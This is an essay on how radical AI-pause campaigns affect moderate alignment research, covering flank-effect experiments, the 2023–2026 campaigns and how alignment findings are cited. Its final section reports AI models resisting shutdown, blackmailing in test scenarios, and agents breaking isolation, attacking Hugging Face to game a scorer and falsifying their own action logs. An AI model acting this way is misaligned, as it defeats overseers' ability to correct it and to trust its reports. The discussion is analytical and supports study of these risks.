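Radical campaigners can also help moderate ones by posing a threat. A government that fears disruption may make a deal with the group it finds most acceptable. Rooney (2024), in *Harmony in Discord*, describes the political scientist Devashree Gupta's account of when this happens. Officials have to see that the movement is divided, and the moderates have to be willing and able to set themselves apart from the radicals. Officials also need a reason to bargain, since they would rather concede nothing. Even a cheap concession uses money they wanted for something else, and it may annoy their own supporters. They are more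 likely to bargain if they are too weak to ignore or suppress the movement and if the moderates' demands are cheap.

Radical campaigners can harm moderate ones through contamination, or guilt by association. People who dislike the radicals blame the moderates as well, and the movement's opponents have a strong incentive to encourage this.

A single protest could set off all three reactions in different people. It might lead a voter to like the moderates more, a minister to offer them a deal, and a newspaper to call them extremists. Surveys of the public can measure contrast and contamination, but not willingness to make a deal, because respondents have nothing to bargain with.

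### Radical tactics and radical demands

Radical groups usually differ from moderate ones in both what they want and how they behave, so it is hard to tell from historical cases which difference matters. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated these differences in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people.

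In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. Some read that the first group wanted better conditions on farms and less meat-eating, and others that it wanted people to stop using animal products altogether. The group was also described as either holding peaceful marches or using radical tactics, which included blocking traffic, pouring blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocating violence. Everybody then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

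The second experiment tested the same thing with climate groups and 1,656 participants. The radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group.

| What people had read about the first group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
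|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics by the first group increased support for the second, moderate group in both experiments, by 0.24 points out of 7 and 3.8 points out of 100. Both effects are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 54 percent of the time. People who had read about radical tactics saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike, and support for the wider cause didn't fall.

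The first group's demands made almost no difference to support for the moderates. People had noticed the demands, because in the animal rights experiment a radical demand cut support for the group that made it from 4.46 to 2.53, twice as much as radical tactics did. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public notices what a group has done more than what it says it wants.

The design favoured contrast, since people read about one group straight after the other. Nobody in the experiments tried to persuade them that the two groups were the same. The climate experiment also showed a hint of contamination. Part of the benefit seemed to come from people thinking that others supported the moderates, and once the researchers allowed for this, the remaining effect was negative.

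The experiments also make a slightly different comparison from the one needed by a donor deciding whether to fund PauseAI. Every participant read about two groups, so the experiments compare how people see a moderate group when the other group is radical and when it is also moderate. They can't show whether moderates do better alongside a radical group than on their own.

### Do the results hold up?

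The best evidence from a real protest comes from Britain. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, which wanted an end to new oil and gas projects, blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week. Ostarek and colleagues (*Nature Sustainability*, 2024) reported surveys of 1,415 people before and after the blockade. They linked greater awareness of Just Stop Oil to greater support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, within two weeks. This result is more convincing than one from an invented story because the respondents had followed a real campaign in the news. But the study had no comparison group that missed the protest, and a United Nations climate summit took place at the same time. Someone who began to follow climate news that fortnight might have heard of Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without one causing the other.

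Dasch and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect in an experiment on students protesting about university catering. Support for a peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 out of 7, or half a standard deviation, when a second group was violent. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the experiment with 127 Americans and found an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. With so few people, the margin of error is about 0.35 either way. Kane's result casts doubt on the large effect but can't rule out one as small as 0.14, which would take about 1,600 people to detect reliably.

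*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a much larger experiment in France that is harder to dismiss. It used a representative sample of 8,001 people, some of whom learned about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme protests caused larger reductions. Support for a more moderate climate group did not increase. If the researchers divided people evenly among the conditions, the sample was easily large enough to detect an effect of 0.14.

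Moderates may be able to influence how radicals affect them. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, found that a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only if the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, and not if they endorsed them. This fits Gupta's view that moderates have to set themselves apart.

Researchers also disagree about whether radical protest harms the cause itself. Feinberg and Willer, who later helped find the benefit to moderates, ran six experiments with Kovacheff for *The activist's dilemma* (2020). In all six, extreme protests reduced support for the movement that used them, and in five they also reduced support for its central aim. More recently, Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate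 protests* (2025), blockades and spray paint could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider climate movement or its cause.

In a 2025 review of the research, Chamberlain and Madsen found effects in both directions. According to a summary in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, many studies show that radicals make moderate demands seem more reasonable, but a negative effect is more likely when the radicals are violent. The review treats cases where nothing changes as the exception. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect.

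Local attitudes probably also matter. Hendrik Meyer, who studies climate coverage in Germany, thinks the road blockades by the climate group Last Generation did more harm than good there. Blocking cars may have offended Germans much as violence offends people elsewhere, and the press wrote about the group mainly in terms of extremism and crime.

### Experiments on messages about AI

No one seems to have published an experiment on whether a radical AI campaign changes support for more moderate AI safety work. In 2023, *Go Mobilize* noted that nobody had done significant research on whether AI protests worked at all, and looked for lessons in the European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. Researchers have since studied how people respond to information about AI, but not to answer this question.

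- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less keen on regulation and keener on subsidies for adopting AI.
- Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. They concentrated on what people knew about AI and automation and what they believed about the economic effects.
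- *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes the case for engaging the public on AI risk, with more emphasis on concrete harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and less on catastrophe.

The environmental experiment shows that a short message can change support for AI rules, even if it has nothing to do with extinction or loss of control. Companies could use such messages as easily as campaigners could. But a flank effect depends on people's views of whoever delivers a message, which can differ from their views of the message itself. Someone could find talk of extinction persuasive and still think less of researchers who appear beside protesters, or find it absurd and be relieved to meet a researcher with a modest technical plan.

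Battiston and colleagues' starting point may reassure researchers who fear that radical campaigners will discredit them. If AI became a party issue, politicians would have more reason to treat everyone who worries about it as one group.

### Lawful campaigns with a radical demand

PauseAI makes a drastic demand but pursues it lawfully, without disruptive civil disobedience, which puts it closest to the third row of the table above. Support for the moderates was higher in that row than in the first, where both the demand and the tactics were moderate, by 0.22 points out of 7 in one experiment and 1.8 out of 100 in the other. If the four groups in each experiment were about equal in size, the combined effect is roughly 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.11. The true effect could be a small benefit or nothing, and is unlikely to be serious harm.

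These experiments predict that a lawful pause campaign will do little to change moderates' standing with the public. There is therefore little reason for PauseAI US to expect much help from contrast, or for researchers to fear being tainted by association. Both would need other evidence, perhaps on how people gradually get used to a demand they hear for years, which an experiment lasting a few minutes can't measure.

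Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that moderate groups might gain a little if radical campaigners turned to vandalism or violence. But the French results suggest that support for action on AI could fall. Alignment researchers need people to take the danger seriously more than they need to look good by comparison.

The public may not think a pause is radical. David Krueger argues that voters want one, and if he is right, they would see little contrast between radical and moderate campaigners. A lab executive or minister who thinks a pause would be ruinous could still see that contrast.

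### Alignment researchers are not a moderate protest group

The moderates in these experiments organised demonstrations. Participants already rated their tactics as mild, at just over 2 on a 7-point scale, and rated them as slightly milder when there was also a radical group. A mathematician working on shutdown buttons has no protest tactics to judge, so a radical group has less room to improve the mathematician's image in this way.

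If alignment research seems extreme to people, it is probably because it rests on the idea that AI systems may escape human control. Pause campaigners share that idea and repeat it much more loudly, which could make it either more familiar or sound hysterical. The studies of animal rights groups offer little guidance here because nobody doubts that factory farms exist. Simpson and colleagues left open whether flank effects extend to neighbouring movements, but thought it would depend on whether observers put the movements in the same category. Many people probably group campaigners and alignment researchers under "AI safety".

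These samples also didn't include the people whose opinions matter most to researchers, the few large donors who supply most of the funding. Those donors already know the field well enough to tell a theorist from a protester. Haines's figures are still the closest evidence on how such donors react, but they come from a very different movement more than fifty years ago.

In *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026), 1,907 people read about climate activists and then decided whether to give part of their earnings from a task to a climate charity. People who read hostile coverage gave slightly less than those who read neutral coverage, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring for researchers who worry about bad press, although a person giving away a small payment isn't much like a foundation awarding grants.

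The threat mechanism could matter with labs and officials, and alignment researchers are well placed to benefit from it. They mostly ask for grants, computing power and access to models, which cost a government or a lab far less than a pause. By Gupta's reasoning, an official who felt obliged to do something about AI might well fund alignment research to avoid doing more. Bostrom similarly suggested that a failed call for a pause could increase safety funding. But this requires a movement strong enough to worry officials, and the public surveys can't show how strong it would have to be.

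If the Austrian result carries over to AI, researchers would do better to keep their distance from campaigns that scientists such as Stuart Russell have supported, though endorsing a lawful conference is surely less damaging than endorsing vandalism. But doing so could weaken the pressure that might have persuaded officials to fund them.

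## What happened to moderate safety work as AI campaigns grew

Real campaigns reach the officials, lab leaders and donors whom survey experiments leave out. These campaigns have kept growing since 2023. Moderates here are people who test models, research alignment or ask for audits and government institutes without asking anyone to stop developing AI. They gained ground in 2023, lost some of it in Washington in 2025 and won some back in 2026.

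### The 2023 letter

The first large campaign for an AI pause was also a request for alignment funding. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023. The signers asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't. They also wanted labs and outside experts to write shared safety rules during the pause, and governments to pay for technical safety research.

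None of the leading labs paused, but milder steps followed. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none had signed the call for a pause. In November Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models.

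This looks like a positive radical flank effect. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter, and many officials would have worried about AI anyway. Earlier that March, Britain had also announced the taskforce that later became its institute, although ministers first wanted it largely to help the country build and adopt the technology. The letter didn't start the programme, but it may have pushed ministers towards safety.

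The letter did more for the campaigners. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May, that the letter inspired its name, and that the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. Moderates also came under pressure to take sides. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* that he was busy promoting responsible scaling policies when several people urged him to say publicly whether he favoured a pause.

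### Washington turns against "AI safety"

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, declared the previous administration's "obsession" with AI safety over. That August, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had attacked the "doomer" narrative. He argued that rival companies' models were performing about equally well, so no godlike superintelligence was pulling ahead. By January 2026 Sacks was warning that too much "pessimism" could lose America the AI race (Bove, 2026).

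Moderates have continued much of their safety work, though no longer under the name "safety". The renamed centre has voluntary agreements with most frontier companies to test their models before launch, according to the Washington Examiner.

Sacks had reasons unrelated to pause campaigns for opposing moderate proposals. In June 2026, by then out of the White House, he said that America led China by only six to nine months and could lose that lead under an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US drug regulator (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). A month later he cited Kimi K3, a strong new Chinese model, as a reason not to hold up American companies. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) described this as a possible reply to Anthropic, which had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent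 safety tests.

There are signs of guilt by association, though. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) describes the policy debate before May 2026 as a fight between accelerationists and doomers, and defines doomers as people who want extensive testing before a model's general release. Many alignment researchers who have never supported a pause fit that definition. If policymakers used the word that loosely, moderates gained little from looking reasonable beside PauseAI. But moderates might have been called doomers even without PauseAI, since many of them also talk about extinction.

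The Superintelligence Statement appeared in October 2025, during this backlash. Its supporters on the left and right included Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, some of them modest safety rules. That was a loss for moderates, but Republicans in Congress had tried to block such laws months before the statement. It is hard to attribute any gain or loss for moderates to the statement.

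Broad coalitions became easier to assemble. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute among its endorsers, alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the actors' union. In March 2026, at least, the latter three were willing to appear beside a group that wants to halt AI.

### Marches, a conference and four roles

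A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. In February 2026 about 300 marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI organised the march with groups that care more about AI's present harms, and says that at the closing assembly people who had come because of those harms also agreed on a pause.

The same month, PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, which eight members attended. According to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the conference led Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest moving the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development once models passed certain capability thresholds. That is much milder than a pause, and if the EU adopted it, it would be a good example of campaigners shifting the middle ground.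 So far it is one politician's suggestion, and the group that published the account was raising money at the time. Benifei already knew the subject well and might have made the suggestion elsewhere.

PauseAI's British chapter has a stronger claim to have helped moderate safety work. It organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 60 policymakers signed it. In its article about the letter, TIME established that Google DeepMind had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. This was a specific gain for moderates, and it came soon after a public complaint. But Google could have been planning to provide access anyway, and the campaigners had asked for little.

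PauseAI explains its methods with a scheme by Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements. Moyer argued in 2001 that lasting movements need people in four roles, and tend to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes apply the scheme to AI as follows:

- **Citizens** understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Science communicators belong here, as do experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and researchers who leave labs over safety.
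- **Change agents** organise citizens into a body of voters that politicians can see and count. PauseAI puts itself here.
- **Reformers** work through institutions by briefing politicians and drafting policy, like MIRI and ControlAI.
- **Rebels** force the issue onto the public agenda through opposition and defiance.

Da Rui and Fournes expect most readers to class PauseAI with the rebels because it holds protests, but they say the protests are meant to show how many people care. They refuse the rebel role because parts of the industry already portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants. In their view, if PauseAI fit that image, it would lose credibility and make it harder for ordinary people to admit that they were worried. They list an association with violence among the ways the group could fail and call it "catastrophic" unless the group acts fast, so they promise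 to disown anyone who advocates violence.

The scheme sorts groups by method, so MIRI counts as a reformer even though it wants a halt that could last decades. This agrees with the survey experiments, in which tactics mattered more than demands. The scheme also leaves PauseAI in an awkward position, because PauseAI accepts that movements need radicals but doesn't want to be mistaken for one. An alignment researcher who keeps away from PauseAI is making much the same choice.

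### Threats and an attack

Stop AI came closer to the rebel role. Its two founders were involved in PauseAI until Holly Elmore, by her own account, "kicked them out" for wanting to break the law. They then protested at OpenAI's offices, and one went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police the other founder was threatening to murder people there. Stop AI says it removed both men that year and remains committed to nonviolence.

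On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked Sam Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. None openly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute's president in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

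The attack immediately hurt lawful campaigners. Elmore was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and had to answer questions about the suspect when she landed. PauseAI complained in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that some commentators were using the crime to portray the wider AI safety movement as extremist.

One critic, the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, told Goldman that constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. This criticism could harm alignment researchers as much as campaigners, because many researchers give the same warning. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can also encourage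 extremism. PauseAI similarly argues that frightened people are more dangerous on their own than in a peaceful movement. The case of one suspect who had visited both groups' forums is not enough evidence to settle the disagreement.

Lasting damage to research is hard to find. The nearest thing to a reaction from a funder is SFC's unwillingness to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, and it may have had other reasons for that. OpenAI is where you would expect the strongest reaction, since it went through both the lockdown and the attack. Yet about 350 of its employees publicly signed a letter about slowing AI less than four months after the attack. (A list of signatures can't show how many others the violence put off.)

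### Pacing the Frontier

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had signatures from 1,134 employees of leading AI companies when it appeared on 28 July 2026 (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The total later passed 1,300.

The signers argue that AI's capabilities might soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it, because leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Society may therefore need the option to gain time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. In their view, competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow all frontier AI development together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down now.

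The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The table gives Andrew Trask's early count, which uses staff totals from LinkedIn and appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
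|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. AFP's *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare* reported that Altman did not sign it but said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that Hassabis, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and their companies had not backed it.

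The signers wanted different things. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball of OpenAI had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's, according to his comment in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Ball's colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A Google DeepMind safety researcher who signed as Xerxes gave a reason closer to alignment research, writing that people can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

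MIRI's Nate Soares called the letter progress but "softpedaling". He thought "security measures" and "oversight" made the danger sound like an ordinary problem, and he would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. Other critics complained that the labs wanted to shut out new competitors, that China wouldn't wait, or that the signers could stop working on AI themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected these objections and found merit in all of them. *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), by Robert O'Callahan, answered the charge of hidden motives. He said he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed every signer he knew was sincere.

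### Radical pressure or alarming events?

The letter's wording is the best evidence that radicals made it respectable. Mowshowitz thinks it won so many signatures partly because it used the word "pacing" and avoided words like "pause" and "shutdown". One OpenAI employee called it the first letter of its kind they had found reasonable. The AI Daily Brief summed up Ball's view as "not Pause AI 2.0". These people compared the letter with more radical demands and preferred it, as a contrast effect predicts.

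The order of events points more towards the technology:

- On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.
- On 4 June it said Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and that the world should have the option to slow or pause so that alignment research could keep up (Pigman, 2026, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*).
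- The next Monday OpenAI called for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.
- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face.
- A week later came *Pacing the Frontier*.

The AI Daily Brief says the break-in was "almost certainly" the main catalyst. It probably explains why so many people signed when they did. But the idea didn't come from the break-in, because both companies had taken much the same position about six weeks earlier. The letter is about automated AI research and doesn't mention the break-in. Rapid progress seems to have been the signers' reason for acting, with the break-in adding urgency.

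Mowshowitz reprints statements from eight signers, none of whom credits a campaign. But people don't always notice or admit what influenced them. MIRI was warning about self-improving AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Alexander called the letter a landmark on the road that MIRI and other organisations he trusts had been following. If he is right, years of argument within a small community may have mattered more than the recent marches.

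Mowshowitz complained that, despite the careful wording, many opponents ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down now, and some lumped the signers in with people who campaign against data centres.

### Moderates who joined the campaign

Some moderates have since become more radical. In autumn 2026 Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* began collecting signatures for a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Its backers include Mark Rober and other popular video makers, whose channels together have more than 300 million subscribers. The Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. In 2023 it asked only that governments take extinction seriously, and it still does its own safety research.

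Here, moderates influenced campaigners. Team Human cites *Pacing the Frontier* and the lab chiefs' calls for a slowdown as reasons for governments to act. In November a US congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn the public before Congress regulated the companies, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). Research on flank effects usually treats radicals and moderates as separate groups with fixed demands. When a research nonprofit helps run a slowdown campaign, the public has less reason to distinguish radicals from moderates.

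Team Human's plan is to track AI chips and have the major powers agree to an enforced speed limit. Unlike the 2023 letter, it doesn't ask governments to fund safety research. If the campaign succeeded, alignment researchers would gain time but not necessarily money.

### What moderates got in 2026

By the summer of 2026 moderates had several proposals for the US government. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Amodei's call for mandatory safety testing and Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the government, that would test models before release. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools for slowing AI down.

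Progress was uneven. In May, technology billionaires talked Trump out of an executive order on AI (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). In June he signed one that set up a voluntary system for companies to share certain advanced models with the government. *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (Hashim) said that a bill to build up federal oversight of AI would probably fail, largely because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms.

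On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported.

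The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

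Moderates therefore won promises of outside checks, but not mandatory testing, government power to block releases or a way to slow frontier AI development. Most of what they won seems to have come from fear of cyberattacks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that such fears had twice that summer forced the administration to improvise rules, first for Anthropic's new models and then for GPT-5.6. The companies may also have accepted audits to head off something worse, as the threat version of the flank effect predicts. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence. But the lab chiefs had been asking for outside testing since at least July, so they may simply have wanted it.

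### What timing cannot show

PauseAI grew throughout this period, including the year when moderates lost influence in Washington. Moderates did best soon after GPT-4 and Claude Mythos appeared, and worst in the first year of a new presidency. Their success tracked changes in AI and in government more closely than it tracked PauseAI's size.

The campaign may still have helped. Da Rui and Fournes expect a movement to matter most when a shocking event creates a brief opportunity and organised people are ready to use it. If they are right, moderates would make their gains just after such events. But the same would happen if the events alone were enough, so the timing fits both explanations. Advances in AI can also alarm volunteers and officials at the same time, so campaigns and moderate policies could grow together even if neither affected the other.

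Any timeline would miss some effects. PauseAI has much more reason to publicise a politician who moved towards its position than one it annoyed. A donor who stops funding alignment research after reading about a firebombing may never tell anyone why.

Learning how one decision was made can be more informative than comparing the dates of events over many years. If Google's records showed that it already planned to give Britain's institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro before PauseAI's letter, the campaign would lose its best example of helping moderates. If they showed that managers changed their minds after TIME's article, the campaign would have a much stronger claim to have helped than the timing alone can support.

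## How alignment findings are used for and against slowing AI

Campaigners and legislators use alignment findings to argue for slowing AI, while companies and opponents of regulation use some of the same findings to argue that development can continue. A finding is easier to trace than a campaign's influence because it has a date, a method and figures that people either repeat or leave out.

### Blackmail and shutdown tests

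In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which it put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company. In the best-known version, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's post, in which the company wrote that models from every major provider it tested showed "at least some willingness" to do harm of this kind, and that it knew of no such case in real use.

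Palisade Research ran a simpler test the same year. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one.

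Palisade's result reached a much larger audience within days. In a Wall Street Journal opinion piece on 1 June 2025, Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the AI company AE Studio, described it along with an earlier version of the blackmail test. He gave both of Palisade's figures but opened by saying that a model had rewritten its own code to avoid being shut down. o3 had actually edited a short script in its test environment, not its own code. Rosenblatt wanted America to invest in alignment research so that it could beat China, and he didn't ask for a slowdown.

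Jan Leike later used the blackmail test as part of his case that alignment was improving, noting that blackmail had nearly disappeared in newer Claude models. But a contrived test that can exaggerate a danger can also exaggerate an improvement, since training may teach a model to behave well mainly in situations that resemble the test.

### The ape-language critique

The best-known criticism of this research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. It compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers lived with their animals and reported their most impressive signs. Funding for the field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimp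 called Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting him.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems may come to scheme, and they want better evidence because the danger could be serious. They think that too many studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in language that implies beliefs and desires. Their examples show how much can go missing between an experiment and a headline:

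- OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had deceived a gig worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using the worker and had browsed the web on the model's behalf.
- In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, which does support the claim. But the definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, and these might just have been bad ones.
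- In the blackmail study, the researchers acknowledged that their story ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure.

They also suggest a simple control for the shutdown tests, in which a model is told both to finish its problems and to let itself be shut down. Researchers could give the model equally conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, the shutdown result would be weak evidence of self-preservation.

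Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, ran a similar test in July 2025. When they told the models plainly that the shutdown order took priority, the models stopped resisting. Palisade replied with a larger study in which some models still interfered with the shutdown after being explicitly told not to, though how often they did so varied a lot with the wording.

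*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims that people easily confuse: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations today, that some future systems will do so unless developers intervene, and that some will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments bear directly on the first claim, though the paper argues that most of the results for twelve of the models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. Campaigners who cite o3 as a preview of human extinction need the third claim to be true.

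Researchers can reply that a single example is enough to prove that something is possible. A study of a model that lied about simulated insider trading made only this claim and drew no conclusion about how often such lies would happen in practice. This is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't justify citing the study as proof that models routinely deceive people. Researchers can also reply that an agent that disables a safeguard does the same damage whether or not it has anything like an intention. But predicting when an agent will do this again still requires a theory of why it happened.

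### From the Hugging Face break-in to Congress

By the summer of 2026, campaigners could cite a real incident instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI's agents had broken into a company, and OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

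Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they got them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions and succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

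On 10 August, sixteen days before the report came out, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, so the detailed research can't have prompted his call. The break-in itself clearly mattered to him. TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) shows that he relied on news of agents escaping control, a story about AI-designed viruses and Yoshua Bengio's remark that the incidents should be a "wake-up call". The following month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

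The report had more effect on journalists and people in the industry. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* used it to correct an earlier claim that the agents were seeking an answer key, and argued that the calls for a slowdown deserved consideration. It also quoted Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, as saying that no lab had a robust solution and that efforts to pace AI development could give everyone time to find one. Perez was using an alignment finding to support the option of slowing down, much as the complementarity argument predicts.

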